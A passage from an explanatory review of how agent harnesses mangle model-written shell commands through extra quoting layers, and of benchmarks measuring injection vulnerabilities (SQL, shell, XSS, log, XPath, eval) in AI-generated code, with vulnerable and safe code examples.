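| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.8% | -64.3 | 57.1% | +30.4 | -33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30.4% | -55.4 | 30.4% | 0.0 | -55.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.6% | -58.9 | 14.3% | -5.4 | -64.3 |

Damage ranged from 55.4 to 73.2 points. Of the 415 commands that worked on the direct path, only 123 also worked on the nested one. Awkward text was only part of the reason. The models also lost 28.6 to 57.1 points on the benign controls, because their commands contain double quotation marks and dollar signs even when the text is ordinary, as in the greeting example.

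Checking the commands in advance would have caught relatively few of these failures. When Li and colleagues ran ShellCheck on the replies, it flagged 34.6% of those that failed only on the nested path and 11.4% of those that survived. Each command was well formed on its own, and ShellCheck had no information about the string that would surround it.

The warning raised six models' scores by 30.4 to 60.7 points but did not help the two weakest. It also separated models that had scored similarly. Gemini 3.5 Flash was one task ahead of GPT-5.6-sol on the direct path but 18 tasks behind on the nested path with the warning. Several other pairs also switched order, but by margins too small to mean much.

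The six models that improved were adapting their commands to the path, not just taking more care. When the software ran their warned replies directly, without outer quotation marks, they scored 28.6 to 64.3 points lower than with their plain replies. As with the repaired note, nothing removed the extra backslashes. The scores of Qwen3.5-27B and Flash-Lite changed by only 1.8 points, or one task, in this comparison, which suggests that they mostly ignored the warning.

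Compensation was also uneven across kinds of task. Averaged over the eight models, the warning restored 50.0 points in writing JSON and 46.9 in replacing text with `sed`, but only 18.8 in handling awkward file names. In finding files by pattern, scores fell by a further 12.5 points. Li and colleagues draw a line between explicit hazards, which a model can see in the text it has to preserve, and implicit ones. The implicit kind may include the model's own code. Take a loop that follows the standard advice to quote its variables:

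```bash
for f in *.txt; do cp -- "$f" backup/; done
```

On the nested path, the outer shell replaces `$f` before the loop begins, usually with an empty string because the variable has no value yet. A model that carefully escapes the user's text could easily overlook a dollar sign it wrote itself.

These results held when Li and colleagues collected two more sets of replies from each model. Damage was large in all three sets, varying by at most 7.1 points for any one model. Compensation varied more, by up to 12.5 points for Opus 4.8, but it was zero for Qwen3.5-27B in every set. On 42 unpublished hazardous texts, GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 4.8 both scored 92.9% on the direct path and below 20% on the nested path. The warning raised GPT-5.6-sol's nested score to 97.6%, slightly above its direct score, but raised Opus 4.8's only to 42.9%.

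The amount of damage depends on the design, because the nested path deliberately omits the escaping that a careful programmer would add. The figures show how badly such a path damages commands, but they don't measure how often agents encounter one. It does happen in practice, since five of the 17 public reports that Li and colleagues kept involve a second parser.

### Real ssh, single quotation marks and JSON

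The nested path is artificial, so Li and colleagues also sent the plain replies through a real `ssh` connection to the same machine, using the form `ssh localhost "R"`. The damage was identical for seven of the eight models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one more task than through the nested path. They also sent the warned replies of six models over this connection. Compensation was identical for five, and Flash-Lite's differed by two tasks. The artificial path is therefore a good substitute for a remote command in double quotation marks.

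A model might do well on the nested path just because it has learned to put backslashes in front of everything. To test this, Li and colleagues warned models about one of two wrappers, `bash -c "R"` or `bash -c 'R'`, and ran each reply in both. The wrappers need different escaping because dollar signs and backticks cause trouble in the first and apostrophes in the second.

GPT-5.6-sol followed the warning's description of the wrapper closely. When the warning mentioned double quotation marks, it passed 54 tasks in the double-quote wrapper and seven in the single-quote wrapper. When the warning mentioned single quotation marks, it passed 53 in the single-quote wrapper and ten in the double-quote wrapper. Averaged over both warnings, its pass rate was 80.4 percentage points higher when the description was accurate than when it was inaccurate. The difference was 77.7 points for GPT-5.5, 65.2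 for Opus 5, and between 18.8 and 25.0 for Opus 4.8 and two smaller Claude models.

Qwen3.5-27B passed 17 tasks in the double-quoted wrapper and 11 in the single-quoted one, regardless of which wrapper it had been warned about. Flash-Lite did 19.6 points worse with an accurate description than with an inaccurate one. Strong models can evidently work out the effects of a particular set of quoting rules, while weaker ones either can't or don't.

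The last replay replaced the outer shell with JSON, the format of most tool calls. The JSON standard requires an escape for every quotation mark, backslash and control character inside a string, in the passage that Collier (2023) quotes in *RFC Errata*. Control characters include line breaks. A serialiser, the library function that turns data into JSON, adds these escapes automatically, and the matching decoder removes them. Careless software might paste the command into a JSON string instead:

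```text
{"command": "echo "Hello there" > greeting.txt"}
```

The JSON parser finds the end of the string after `echo` and rejects the rest. It accepts other commands but changes them. In `grep`, a common search tool, `\b` marks the edge of a word, but in JSON it is the code for a backspace. `grep '\bcat\b' notes.txt` would therefore search for "cat" between two backspace characters and find nothing.

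In this replay, pasting in the command without escaping it lowered the six models' scores by 51.8 to 66.1 points, about as much as the second shell did. Their scores did not fall with a correct serialiser, so adding another parser is harmless if the software that builds the string escapes the command for it.

### Escaping at the join, or using a file

The same is true of shells. In one variant of the nested path, Li and colleagues escaped each reply as the software inserted it into the outer command. All 448 plain replies then had the same result as on the direct path. The 292 commands that the second parser had broken worked again, and the 33 that had failed on the direct path still failed.

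Python's standard library has a function for this, called `quote`. Python's documentation applies it twice to a command for `ssh`, first to the file name and then to the whole command. For the file called `hi there`, that would be:

```python
from shlex import quote

command = "touch " + quote("hi there")
remote = "ssh host " + quote(command)
```

The result is unpleasant to read:

```bash
ssh host 'touch '"'"'hi there'"'"''
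```

The local shell removes one layer of quoting, the remote shell removes the other, and `touch` receives a single file name. Each parser needs its own layer, with the last parser's quoting applied first. A program can add these layers mechanically, but a model has to reproduce them one character at a time. The function's documentation does not guarantee that it works for Windows shells or other shells that depart from POSIX, the standard that defines the common Unix shell syntax.

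Layering can also be wrong when the user wants a variable filled in early. ShellCheck's documentation page *SC2029* discusses `ssh host "echo $HOSTNAME"`, which prints the name of the user's own computer because the local shell fills in the variable first. ShellCheck warns about this, but the page acknowledges that it may be intentional. Escaping the whole command at the join would make the server fill in its own name instead. A harness that receives a finished command doesn't face this ambiguity, because it should deliver exactly what the model wrote.

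The other repair is to save the reply as a temporary script and have Bash run the file. The outer command then contains only the file's name, so the reply never passes through the extra parser. With this repair, too, all 448 replies gave the same result as on the direct path. In a further test on 42 unpublished tasks with three models, it fixed all 87 commands that had failed only on the nested path and none of the 15 that had failed on the direct path. However, the software has to create the file, make it available wherever the command will run, and remove it afterwards.

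Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither repair is new. Both require the harness developer to control the point where the strings are joined, which may not be possible if another service adds the extra shell later.

### Whose bug is it?

The harness caused the failures in the replay. According to the plain instruction, Bash would receive the reply verbatim. The model wrote a command that was correct on that basis, but the harness did not pass it on verbatim. A better model would not have helped much. GPT-5.5 passed every task on the direct path, but its pass rate fell to 28.6% without verbatim delivery.

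Real harnesses do break correct commands. Chen and Konka fixed one such bug in the code editor Zed, in a change titled *terminal: Fix heredoc commands failing in agent shell*. To stop programs from waiting for keyboard input, Zed put an opening parenthesis before each of its AI agent's commands and `) </dev/null` after it. If the command ended in a heredoc, the result looked like this:

```bash
(cat <<EOF
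hello
EOF) </dev/null
```

A heredoc's closing marker must stand alone on its line. Here a closing parenthesis followed it, so the shell never found the end of the text and reported a syntax error. Adding a line break before the parenthesis fixed the problem. The same parentheses had earlier caused a worse failure in fish, a shell that uses parentheses to run a command and insert its output. According to Zed's description of the earlier fix, every command failed when fish users ran Claude Code in the editor.

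If the instructions describe the path accurately, the remaining failures are mostly due to the model. GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each passed all 56 tasks on the nested path at their best settings, so every task is solvable there. The matched gap is then a fair measure of the model's share of the failures. At default settings, it was 3.6 points for GPT-5.6-sol, 33.9 for Opus 4.8 and 55.4 for Qwen3.5-27B. The test is somewhat strict because it forbids the temporary scripts that agents often resort to.

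The model is also responsible when it writes the whole `ssh` or `docker exec` command, because it composes both layers. QuoteBench's warned replies are the closest evidence for that case, but they aren't an exact match because an agent that writes the outer command can choose single quotes or a different method.

When the harness controls the join, escaping works better than a warning. Escaping restored every command that had worked directly, for every model, while the warning left even the strongest models with some additional failures and didn't help the weakest. Using both would be worse than escaping alone, so a developer who adds escaping also has to delete the warning. Once the harness escapes the reply, the inner shell receives it unchanged, as on the direct path, where the six models that heeded the warning lost 28.6 to 64.3 points.

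## How is the injection safety of generated code measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

QuoteBench's final-state checks suit one-off commands, but a program that people keep using must also handle new input text. Researchers evaluate such programs either by static analysis, which ShellCheck applies to scripts, or by dynamic tests, which run the code on chosen inputs to see what it does.

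### One function under both methods

The shop's `find_customer` function from the first section builds its query by joining the surname onto a string. A static analyser parses the code and looks for dangerous constructions, such as a query assembled from pieces and passed to `execute`. If it finds one, it reports the line as a possible case of CWE-89, MITRE's number for SQL injection. The parameterised version joins no strings, so the analyser reports nothing.

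Analysers differ in how much evidence they need before they issue a warning. Bandit, a free analyser for Python, warns about most SQL-like strings assembled from parts. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser and the usual choice in this field, normally looks for a path from outside text, such as a field in a web form, to the query. `find_customer` on its own contains no web form, so CodeQL may not flag it, although Bandit would.

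A dynamic test needs a database and some customers:

```python
cur.execute("CREATE TABLE customers (surname TEXT)")
cur.executemany("INSERT INTO customers VALUES (?)",
                [("Smith",), ("O'Brien",)])

assert find_customer(cur, "Smith") == [("Smith",)]
assert find_customer(cur, "O'Brien") == [("O'Brien",)]
```

The parameterised function passes both checks, and the naive one fails the second. A security test would normally also supply a value meant to widen the query and check whether the function returns rows it should not.

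A failed dynamic test is hard to dispute because the program really did misbehave. But the test covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. A function that deletes every apostrophe might well pass a test with the crafted value, and only a check with a name like O'Brien would expose the bug. The test's author also decides how a failure is classified. The naive function counts as broken if the ordinary functional checks include O'Brien, but as working and insecure if only the security test contains an apostrophe.

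### Copilot in 2021

The first systematic measurement tested GitHub Copilot, which in August 2021 was a preview product that completed code as programmers typed. In *An Empirical Cybersecurity Evaluation of GitHub Copilot's Code Contributions*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs, each easy to complete in a way that introduced a particular weakness. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each and discarded those that would not compile. About 40% of the remaining 1,692 programs were vulnerable.

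The researchers used CodeQL to judge most of the programs and inspected the code themselves where CodeQL could not test for the weakness. They checked each program only for the weakness that its scenario targeted, so a program that passed could still contain others. They also gave Copilot the benefit of the doubt by counting a program as not vulnerable if it assembled an SQL string unsafely but never sent it to a database.

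Later papers still cite the 40% figure, but the researchers chose scenarios where mistakes were likely, so it does not estimate how much of Copilot's everyday output was vulnerable. They also did not check whether the code worked, so a program that updated a record when the scenario called for deleting it could still count as secure.

That omission can badly distort a score. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) applied a method for making models write safer code and got a program unrelated to the task. The program would pass every security test, since code that does nothing useful is rarely dangerous, so a model's security score can rise because its code got worse.

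### CWEval's two tests

CWEval, the 119-task benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used for their 32 models, avoids this by testing whether the same code both works and is secure. The model receives the first line of a function, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use, then writes the body. The comment describes a security-sensitive operation without mentioning security. The security test runs the finished program on input designed to trigger the weakness.

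Santos de Moura and colleagues use four measures. *func@1* is the share of programs that pass the functional tests when the model gets one attempt at each task, and *func-sec@1* is the share that pass both the functional and security tests. The functionality-security gap is the difference between these two shares. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are insecure. The gap and the conditional rate come from an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, *Smarter, but Not Safer* (2026).

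Suppose a benchmark has two tasks and a model writes 100 programs for each:

| | Task A | Task B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 90 | 50 | func@1 = 70% |
| Programs that work and are secure | 60 | 10 | func-sec@1 = 35% |

The gap is 70% minus 35%, or 35 percentage points. Of the 140 programs that work, 70 are insecure, so the conditional vulnerability rate is 50%. A program picked at random from all those the model wrote has a 35% chance of working but being insecure, while one picked from those that passed the functional tests has a 50% chance of being insecure.

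The gap between func@1 and func-sec@1 is informative only alongside the two scores. A weak model can have a small gap because little of its code works, and a model can improve a great deal without narrowing its gap. If func@1 rose from 70% to 90% and func-sec@1 from 35% to 55%, the gap would still be 35 points, but the share of working programs that are insecure would have dropped from 50% to 39%.

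The same measures also exist for more than one attempt. For a task with *n* programs, of which *p* work, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen programs works is:

```text
func@k = 1 - C(n - p, k) / C(n, k)
```

`C(a, b)` is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only programs that fail. With *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *p*/*n*. For func-sec@k, *p* is the number of programs that pass both kinds of test. The benchmark's score on each metric is the average over its tasks.

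Allowing more attempts can make a model look far safer. In task B, only one program in ten is both working and secure, but the chance of finding at least one such program among 50 is 99.9%. The gap in the example falls from 35 points to almost nothing. Santos de Moura and colleagues report results for 50 attempts because these show whether a model can write a secure solution at all. The score for one attempt is the relevant measure for someone who accepts the first program an agent writes.

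Their study, from October 2026, is the largest to use CWEval. It covers 32 models from seven families, two proprietary (Google and OpenAI) and five with downloadable weights (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). It includes three successive releases from each family and, where one exists, a smaller model beside the flagship. The tasks represent 31 entries in MITRE's catalogue and five programming languages (C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python). Each model generated 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800.

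The study excludes Claude models because Cannavale and colleagues had already tested several on the same benchmark. It also tests models rather than agents. Each model completes a single function, without a surrounding project or a chance to run and correct the code. Santos de Moura and colleagues chose such tasks because they could not have separated the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software if they had tested a whole agent.

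### Veracode's series

The longest-running commercial series comes from Veracode, which sells static analysers. It began in July 2025 with more than 100 models, according to Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), and had passed 150 models by the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

Veracode's test has 80 tasks, in which a model completes a function from a comment. Each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses has five tasks. Three of the weaknesses are injection bugs: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (in which a browser treats data as part of a web page's code) and log injection (in which a line break in the data creates a false log entry). The fourth is weak encryption. The prompts do not mention security, and Veracode's own analyser judges the results.

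Veracode reports that 55% of the programs are secure and over 95% have correct syntax. It describes the difference as a gap between code that works and code that works securely, but correct syntax shows only that a program can be parsed. Veracode describes no functional test, so its gap is not comparable with CWEval's, and useless but harmless code could count as secure.

The 55% also does not quite match Veracode's other figures. Each of the four weaknesses has 20 tasks, so their pass rates should average to the overall rate, but they average 49%. The four languages also have 20 tasks each, and their pass rates average 51.5%. Veracode does not explain the difference, but the breakdowns may cover a different set of models or leave out some programs.

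Veracode has a commercial interest in the result, since its report ends by recommending that every organisation build static analysis into its process. Using the same tasks and analyser for every model is still a reasonable way to compare them. The accuracy of the 55% figure depends on how often the analyser errs, which Veracode's update doesn't report.

### Checking the scanners by hand

The same generated code can appear mostly safe or mostly unsafe depending on how it is checked, because static analysers can miss many weaknesses that people find. Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, wrote or adapted 130 Python prompts covering 75 kinds of weakness, gave them to Copilot, and checked each program for the target weakness. Manual inspection found it in 96 programs (73.84%), CodeQL in 24 (18.46%), and Bandit in 14.

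This was a small demonstration, and it probably exaggerates the problem for injection bugs. Its prompts cover 75 kinds of weakness, some of which surely have no matching rule in CodeQL or Bandit, whereas analysers have long checked for SQL injection. Only two of the 130 prompts concern SQL injection, and two more concern operating-system command injection.

A larger check gives a more moderate picture. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had trained reviewers label 1,080 Python programs by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as secure or vulnerable to their target weakness. A second reviewer independently checked a tenth of the programs and agreed almost every time. The reviewers judged 39% to be vulnerable. Firouzi and Ghafari then compared those labels with the reports of CodeQL and Semgrep, another widely used analyser:

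| Analyser | Programs it called vulnerable | Share of vulnerable programs it found | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 20% | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 40% | 54% | 52% |

Semgrep's total almost exactly matches the reviewers' total, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed nearly half of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about as many secure ones. Reporting only Semgrep's total would have hidden these hundreds of errors. CodeQL would have made the model look twice as safe as it was.

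Analysers can also miss injection bugs. Dai and colleagues give an example of a program with a command injection bug in which CodeQL detects nothing, even with GitHub's extended rules for that weakness.

False warnings matter just as much for this subject, because some of them penalise the correct repair. Consider a program that copies a file by passing an argument vector, so that no shell reads the file names:

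```python
subprocess.run(["cp", "--", src, dest])
```

Bandit's rule B603 flags calls like this one with a low-severity warning, as a reminder to check where the input came from. But Bandit files the warning under CWE-78, the category for command injection, so a benchmark that counted every CWE-78 warning as a vulnerability would mark this program as unsafe.

Some researchers allow for these limits when they use the tools. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, a study from August 2026, calls its CodeQL score a proxy for security rather than a guarantee. The study relies on 41 selected rules, adds a manual inspection of 40 programs, and repeats the evaluation on a benchmark that uses another analyser. That is more care than usual. Of the nine 2025 studies of secure code generation that Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed, eight used static analysers, and only four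 of those eight also had people inspect the results.

Analysers may still be useful for comparing models, as Siddiq and Santos suggest. In their data, CodeQL, Bandit and the human inspection all rated Copilot as slightly less secure than InCoder, an open model. An analyser can make many errors and still support a comparison, as long as its errors are similar for each model. But models write in different styles, and an analyser that recognises one way of building a query may miss another. A difference of a few points between two models could therefore come from either the code or the analyser.

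### StarCoder2 above GPT-5.4

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), from the security consultancy IOActive, ranks 23 models and four set-ups of coding applications such as Claude Code on the security of the code they wrote for 730 prompts. The prompts cover 27 languages and 219 categories of vulnerability, many unrelated to injection. Seventy-two automated detectors scored each program, with two points for secure code, one for partial protection and none for vulnerable code.

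StarCoder2, an open 15-billion-parameter model from 2024, scored 62.8%, while GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, scored 59.5%. CodeGemma, with only 7 billion parameters, also scored higher than GPT-5.4. Flood concludes that a model's size and reasoning ability have little to do with how secure its code is.

Another possible explanation is that detectors alone determined the scores. Flood describes no functional test, so a model could score well by writing short or incomplete programs that contain little for a detector to flag. A more capable model that builds the whole feature has more chances to make a mistake. Flood doesn't report how many programs worked or how often the detectors were wrong, so whether this happened can't be determined.

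Chance is a simpler explanation for the order of these two models. Out of 730 programs each, StarCoder2 had 489 that counted as secure and GPT-5.4 had 483, and each model answered each prompt only once. When Flood ran a further test five times per model at a higher randomness setting, GPT-5.4 averaged 76.2% and StarCoder2 72.0%. DeepSeek Coder, which had finished just behind StarCoder2 in the main ranking, came last of the 20 models in the repeated runs. In 13.8% of the individual tests, a model received full marks in one run and zero in another on the same prompt.

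The report's figures are also inconsistent. Its summary gives the share of vulnerable Python programs as 43.4%, while its table of languages gives 60.5%. For Rust, the two figures are 15.2% and 39.0%. The ranking is weak evidence about any particular model, and even weaker evidence about injection bugs, because only some of the report's prompts concern them.

### Public tasks, and few of them

Dynamic tests avoid the analysers' mistakes, but they share two other problems with static benchmarks. The first is contamination, where a model has already seen the test during training. CWEval is older than most of the 32 models, so the newer ones may have learned its tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues accept that this could exaggerate the improvement from one release to the next. Contamination cannot explain the remaining weaknesses, because a model that had memorised secure solutions would be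 unlikely to keep writing insecure ones.

SecurityEval is at least as exposed. Siddiq and Santos adapted 85 of its 130 prompts from public sources, mainly the documentation of the analysers CodeQL and Sonar, which often shows a safe version of the code beside the unsafe one. The obvious remedy is to use unpublished tasks, as Li and colleagues did to check the QuoteBench scores, but the 32-model study relies on CWEval's public tasks.

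The other problem is that benchmarks have few tasks for each weakness. CWEval has 119 tasks covering 31 weaknesses, an average of fewer than four each, and several weaknesses have only one or two. Collecting 100 programs per task measures precisely how a model handles one function, but not how it would handle a different function with the same weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore present their results for individual weaknesses as observations about these tasks rather than general claims.

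Flood is less cautious in the IOActive report, which states that 100% of JavaScript programs were vulnerable to SQL injection and concludes that AI-written JavaScript database code "universally lacks parameterized queries". The 100% figure comes from 27 programs, one from each of 27 configurations, so it reflects a single prompt.

The choice of tasks also affects the overall scores. In the 32-model study, the newest flagships had gaps of 13 to 28 points. SecurityBrief, a trade news site, reports much larger gaps from a test by the researcher Ilya Kabanov, which the security company Checkmarx funded. The newest models solved between 83% and 95% of Kabanov's tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw, which implies a gap of at least 47 points. Both studies count only code that works, so useless programs cannot explain the difference. The percentages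 depend on the tasks as much as on the models, so comparisons are safest between models given the same tasks and tests.

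## Which injection bugs do models avoid in the code they write, and which remain?

Models usually write safe database queries, but when they write a single function they seldom protect text that goes into a web page or a log. In spring 2026, Veracode's analyser passed 82% of the functions in its SQL injection tasks, 15% in its cross-site scripting tasks and 13% in its log injection tasks. The summer rates in Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) are almost the same, at 82.5%, 15.4% and 12.4%.

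These appear to be averages over every model in the series, some of which date from 2023. That would explain why their mean is again below the overall pass rate, since the summer report's 56.3% matches the average of the eleven newest models. The series has more than 100 models, so even if all eleven had scored 15 points higher than their predecessors, the average would have risen by only about 1.5 points.

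GPT-5.5, the best new model, is clearly above these averages. It passed 68% of the 80 tasks, half of which concern SQL injection and weak encryption. Even if it passed all 40 of those, it would still have passed at least 14 of the 40 tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection. That minimum of 35% is low, but it is more than twice the average for either kind.

Santos de Moura and colleagues cover more kinds of injection in their study of 32 models. They report the share of working programs that are insecure.

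### SQL queries

Safe code sends the value as a parameter, as in the second version of the shop's `find_customer` function. Pass rates on Veracode's SQL tasks rose until about late 2024 and have been flat since. Java functions pass only 30% of the time across all four kinds of weakness, compared with 57% to 63% for the other three languages. Veracode found that many models do much worse in Java even on SQL injection.

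The 32-model study by Santos de Moura and colleagues has no separate result for SQL injection, although its benchmark, *CWEval*, tests for it. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe the test, which runs the generated function and checks whether the data is still intact. Santos de Moura and colleagues concentrate on the 16 weaknesses with the highest average rates, and their discussion covers neither SQL injection nor operating-system command injection. The omission may mean that the results for these two bugs were unremarkable, but it doesn't show how often models wrote them.

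Flood's detectors found worse results on some prompts. All 27 configurations failed on the JavaScript prompt, and 19 of them failed on a PostgreSQL prompt. However, SQL injection as a whole is not among Flood's 25 worst categories, so its vulnerability rate must be below the 46.9% of the last category on that list.

### Operating-system commands

Safe code avoids command injection by starting other programs with an argument vector, so that no shell parses the data. There is less evidence on command injection than on the other kinds, because Veracode doesn't test for it and the 32-model study doesn't cover it.

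*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on writing complete backends, the server-side parts of web applications, in 392 tasks that combined 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. In one scenario, the backend compiles code and returns the compiler's feedback, which a careless program might do by pasting a user's text into a shell command. Security experts wrote exploits for every scenario, and these succeeded against about half of the backends that worked.

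That figure, often a reason for alarm about AI-written code, covers exploits of 13 kinds of weakness, so it isn't an injection rate. Some are injection into SQL, shell commands, web pages and evaluated code, and others are problems such as poor access control and badly handled errors. The models are also old, and the newest is from early 2025.

### Web pages

In HTML, the language of web pages, angle brackets mark instructions to the browser. Suppose a customer leaves the comment "Use `<b>` for bold" on the shop's site. If the shop pastes the comment straight into the page, the browser treats `<b>` as an instruction, hides it and shows the words after it in bold. An attacker could use the same opening to add a script, which gives cross-site scripting its name. Safe code escapes the brackets:

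```python
from html import escape

page = "<p>" + escape(comment) + "</p>"
```

The function turns `<b>` into `&lt;b&gt;`, which the browser displays as the three characters the customer typed.

The newest flagship models in the 32-model study varied widely in how often their working programs failed the test for cross-site scripting. None of the working programs from OpenAI's flagship failed, and MiniMax's flagship did almost as well. DeepSeek and Google had also cut their failure rates sharply since their first models in the study, while Z.ai's fell only slightly and Moonshot's rose. Qwen's rate was still at the maximum for both its large and its small model.

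How often a model writes injection bugs can also depend on the programming language. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always escaped the text in Go and Python, where a single function call is enough. In C, the model has to write the escaping function itself, and every working C program it wrote was insecure.

### Log lines and HTTP headers

Log injection is possible because a log normally has one entry per line. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that insecure Python programs from different model families all wrote the message into the log unchanged, in this form:

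```python
f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

If somebody sends a message of two lines, the log looks like this:

```text
[09:30:00] Received: The meeting has moved
See you at three
```

A person can guess what happened, but a program that reads the log line by line will find an entry without a time. Somebody who wanted to deceive the log's readers could include a time in the second line, and it would look like a genuine entry. Safe code removes the line breaks or replaces them with visible codes:

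```python
msg = msg.replace("\r", "\\r").replace("\n", "\\n")
```

HTTP headers have the same weakness. They are lines of information that a server sends ahead of a page or file, such as the name a browser should give a download. If the name contains a line break, the text after the break becomes a separate header. An attacker can use this bug, called response splitting, to control the remaining headers and the page itself. Safe code removes or rejects line breaks in header values.

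Models hardly ever take either precaution. In the 32-model study, the rates of log injection and response splitting were close to the maximum for almost every model, across all model families and programming languages. The insecure header programs checked the header's type, then assigned its value without removing line breaks. The main exception was OpenAI's models when they wrote header code. More than half of GPT-5's working header programs were secure, although OpenAI's newest models lost part of that gain.

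A static analyser and a dynamic test give the same result for log injection, so false warnings cannot explain the low scores. The header injection test probably overstates the risk to a finished application, because some web frameworks block the bug. Django, a widely used Python framework, rejects any header value that contains a line break.

### XPath queries and evaluated expressions

XPath is a language for finding things in XML documents. Its text constants stand between quotation marks, as in SQL, so O'Brien causes the same trouble. Safe code passes the name separately, which the Python library lxml allows:

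```python
# Breaks on O'Brien
tree.xpath("//customer[surname='" + surname + "']")

# Works
tree.xpath("//customer[surname=$name]", name=surname)
```

In the 32-model study, OpenAI's newest models avoided XPath injection, and the Moonshot and Z.ai flagships came close. Most of the working programs from DeepSeek and from Google's flagship were insecure. DeepSeek did well on web pages and badly on XPath, while Moonshot did the reverse, so a good result on one kind of injection doesn't predict a good result on another. The bug was least common in C++, where most programs didn't build the XPath query from the input.

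An evaluated expression is text that a program runs as code. The usual example is a calculator. Python and JavaScript both have an `eval` function that takes a string such as `2+3` and returns 5, so a calculator needs only one line. But `eval` runs any code it receives, using the programming language's rules rather than those of arithmetic. A user who types `2^3`, meaning two cubed, gets 1, because the caret is not the power operator in either language. Safe code parses the expression and accepts only numbers and the operators a calculator needs.

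In BaxBench's calculator scenario, Vero and colleagues found that secure versions were 15.1% longer than insecure ones, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models process). The average difference across all scenarios was 5.9%.

Santos de Moura and colleagues included tasks of this kind only in Python and JavaScript. The Python programs usually parsed the expression with a parser from the standard library. JavaScript's standard library has no such parser, and most JavaScript programs used `eval` or a close equivalent. The bug had almost disappeared from Gemini 2.5 Pro's code, but it reappeared in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Flood's detectors found code injection in 38 of 54 programs, but those programs came from only two prompts.

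### Applications built by coding agents

Except for those from BaxBench and some of Flood's configurations, the rates so far come from models that completed a single function. Coding agents avoid injection bugs in SQL and web pages more often when they build a whole application.

The security company Tenzai gave five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) the same instructions for building three web applications. The instructions specified the functions and technology but did not mention security. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*, the 15 applications contained 69 vulnerabilities but no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting. The researchers' own account, in the 2026 AppSec Day Israel conference programme, gives a total of 70 vulnerabilities and the same finding on injection.

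The researchers were evidently able to find bugs. They used three static analysers and two AI agents that tested the running applications, and people verified every finding. All five coding agents wrote code that an attacker could use to make the server send requests to any address. Four of the five wrote applications that let customers order negative quantities. The coding agents often failed to check whether a user was allowed to do something, and they almost never added unrequested protections, such as a limit on login attempts. Tenzai sells an automated hacking agent, so it also had no commercial reason to play down injection bugs.

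AppSec Day Israel reports that the agents consistently used parameterised SQL queries. At Veracode's average of 82.5%, this would happen only about 6% of the time, even if each of the 15 applications had involved just one choice between a safe and an unsafe query. In a smaller comparison by Amplifying, Claude Code and Codex each built an application three times with Next.js, a JavaScript framework. They also parameterised their SQL every time, although their overall security scores were only 73% and 75%.

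The results for the JavaScript prompt in Flood's report are hard to reconcile with these, because Claude Code, Codex and Cursor were among the 27 configurations that failed it. Either that prompt was unusually difficult or the detector was wrong about some of the programs. The Tenzai result is also limited, because it covers only fifteen applications, which share three designs. Even if they were a random sample, finding none affected would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

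A larger study comes from Xint, which sells an automated scanner. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* covers 27 small applications that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built from scratch, either as a URL shortener or as a message board. It also covers Gnuboard7, a large content management system that an AI had rewritten from an older version to make it more secure. Xint expected to find many injection bugs, but found few in the new applications:

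| Findings | 27 new applications | Gnuboard7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting and other output injection | 3 | 32 |
| Command and code injection | 0 | 9 |
| All kinds of vulnerability | 196 | 238 |

SQL injection is not a category in Xint's results. According to Xint, recent models use prepared statements (a form of parameterised query) and libraries that generate the SQL.

Xint says in one place that it proved each finding was exploitable, but says in its caveats that nobody ran them as live exploits. They are best treated as warnings somebody has checked against the code. The Gnuboard7 figures come from a single application, and Xint does not separate bugs the AI introduced from any it carried over. Even so, the figures are a reason not to assume that a large system will be as free of injection bugs as a small message board.

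These application tests provide little evidence that models avoid injection into logs and headers. Neither account of Tenzai's test mentions log injection or response splitting, and Xint groups several kinds of output injection into one category. The best available evidence on these two bugs is therefore the poor results from tests of single functions.

### Why the results on cross-site scripting differ

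Veracode's average pass rate for cross-site scripting is 15%, yet Tenzai found no exploitable case in 15 applications. Both results can be right, because the agents in Tenzai's test did not have to escape the text themselves. In React, a popular framework for building web pages, a programmer can display a customer's comment like this:

```jsx
<p>{comment}</p>
```

React inserts the comment as text, so `<b>` appears on the page as `<b>`. The Python example that joins strings has to call `escape` to do the same, and leaving out the call creates a bug. The 32-model study tests whether models remember to escape, because Peng and colleagues designed CWEval's tasks to depend on outside libraries as little as possible. A model that always forgets could fail every one of those tasks and still build a safe page in React.

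The studies also count different things. Veracode's analyser reports a function if outside text can reach a page without being escaped, while Tenzai counted only bugs that an attacker could exploit in the finished application. Tenzai's researchers noticed that the agents' code often accepted input without cleaning it, but the frameworks made this harmless. Leaving the input alone is arguably the better design, because text should be escaped when it enters the page, and cleaning it earlier can damage it, for example by deleting the apostrophe in O'Brien. However, the text becomes dangerous if another part of the application later uses it without the framework's protection.

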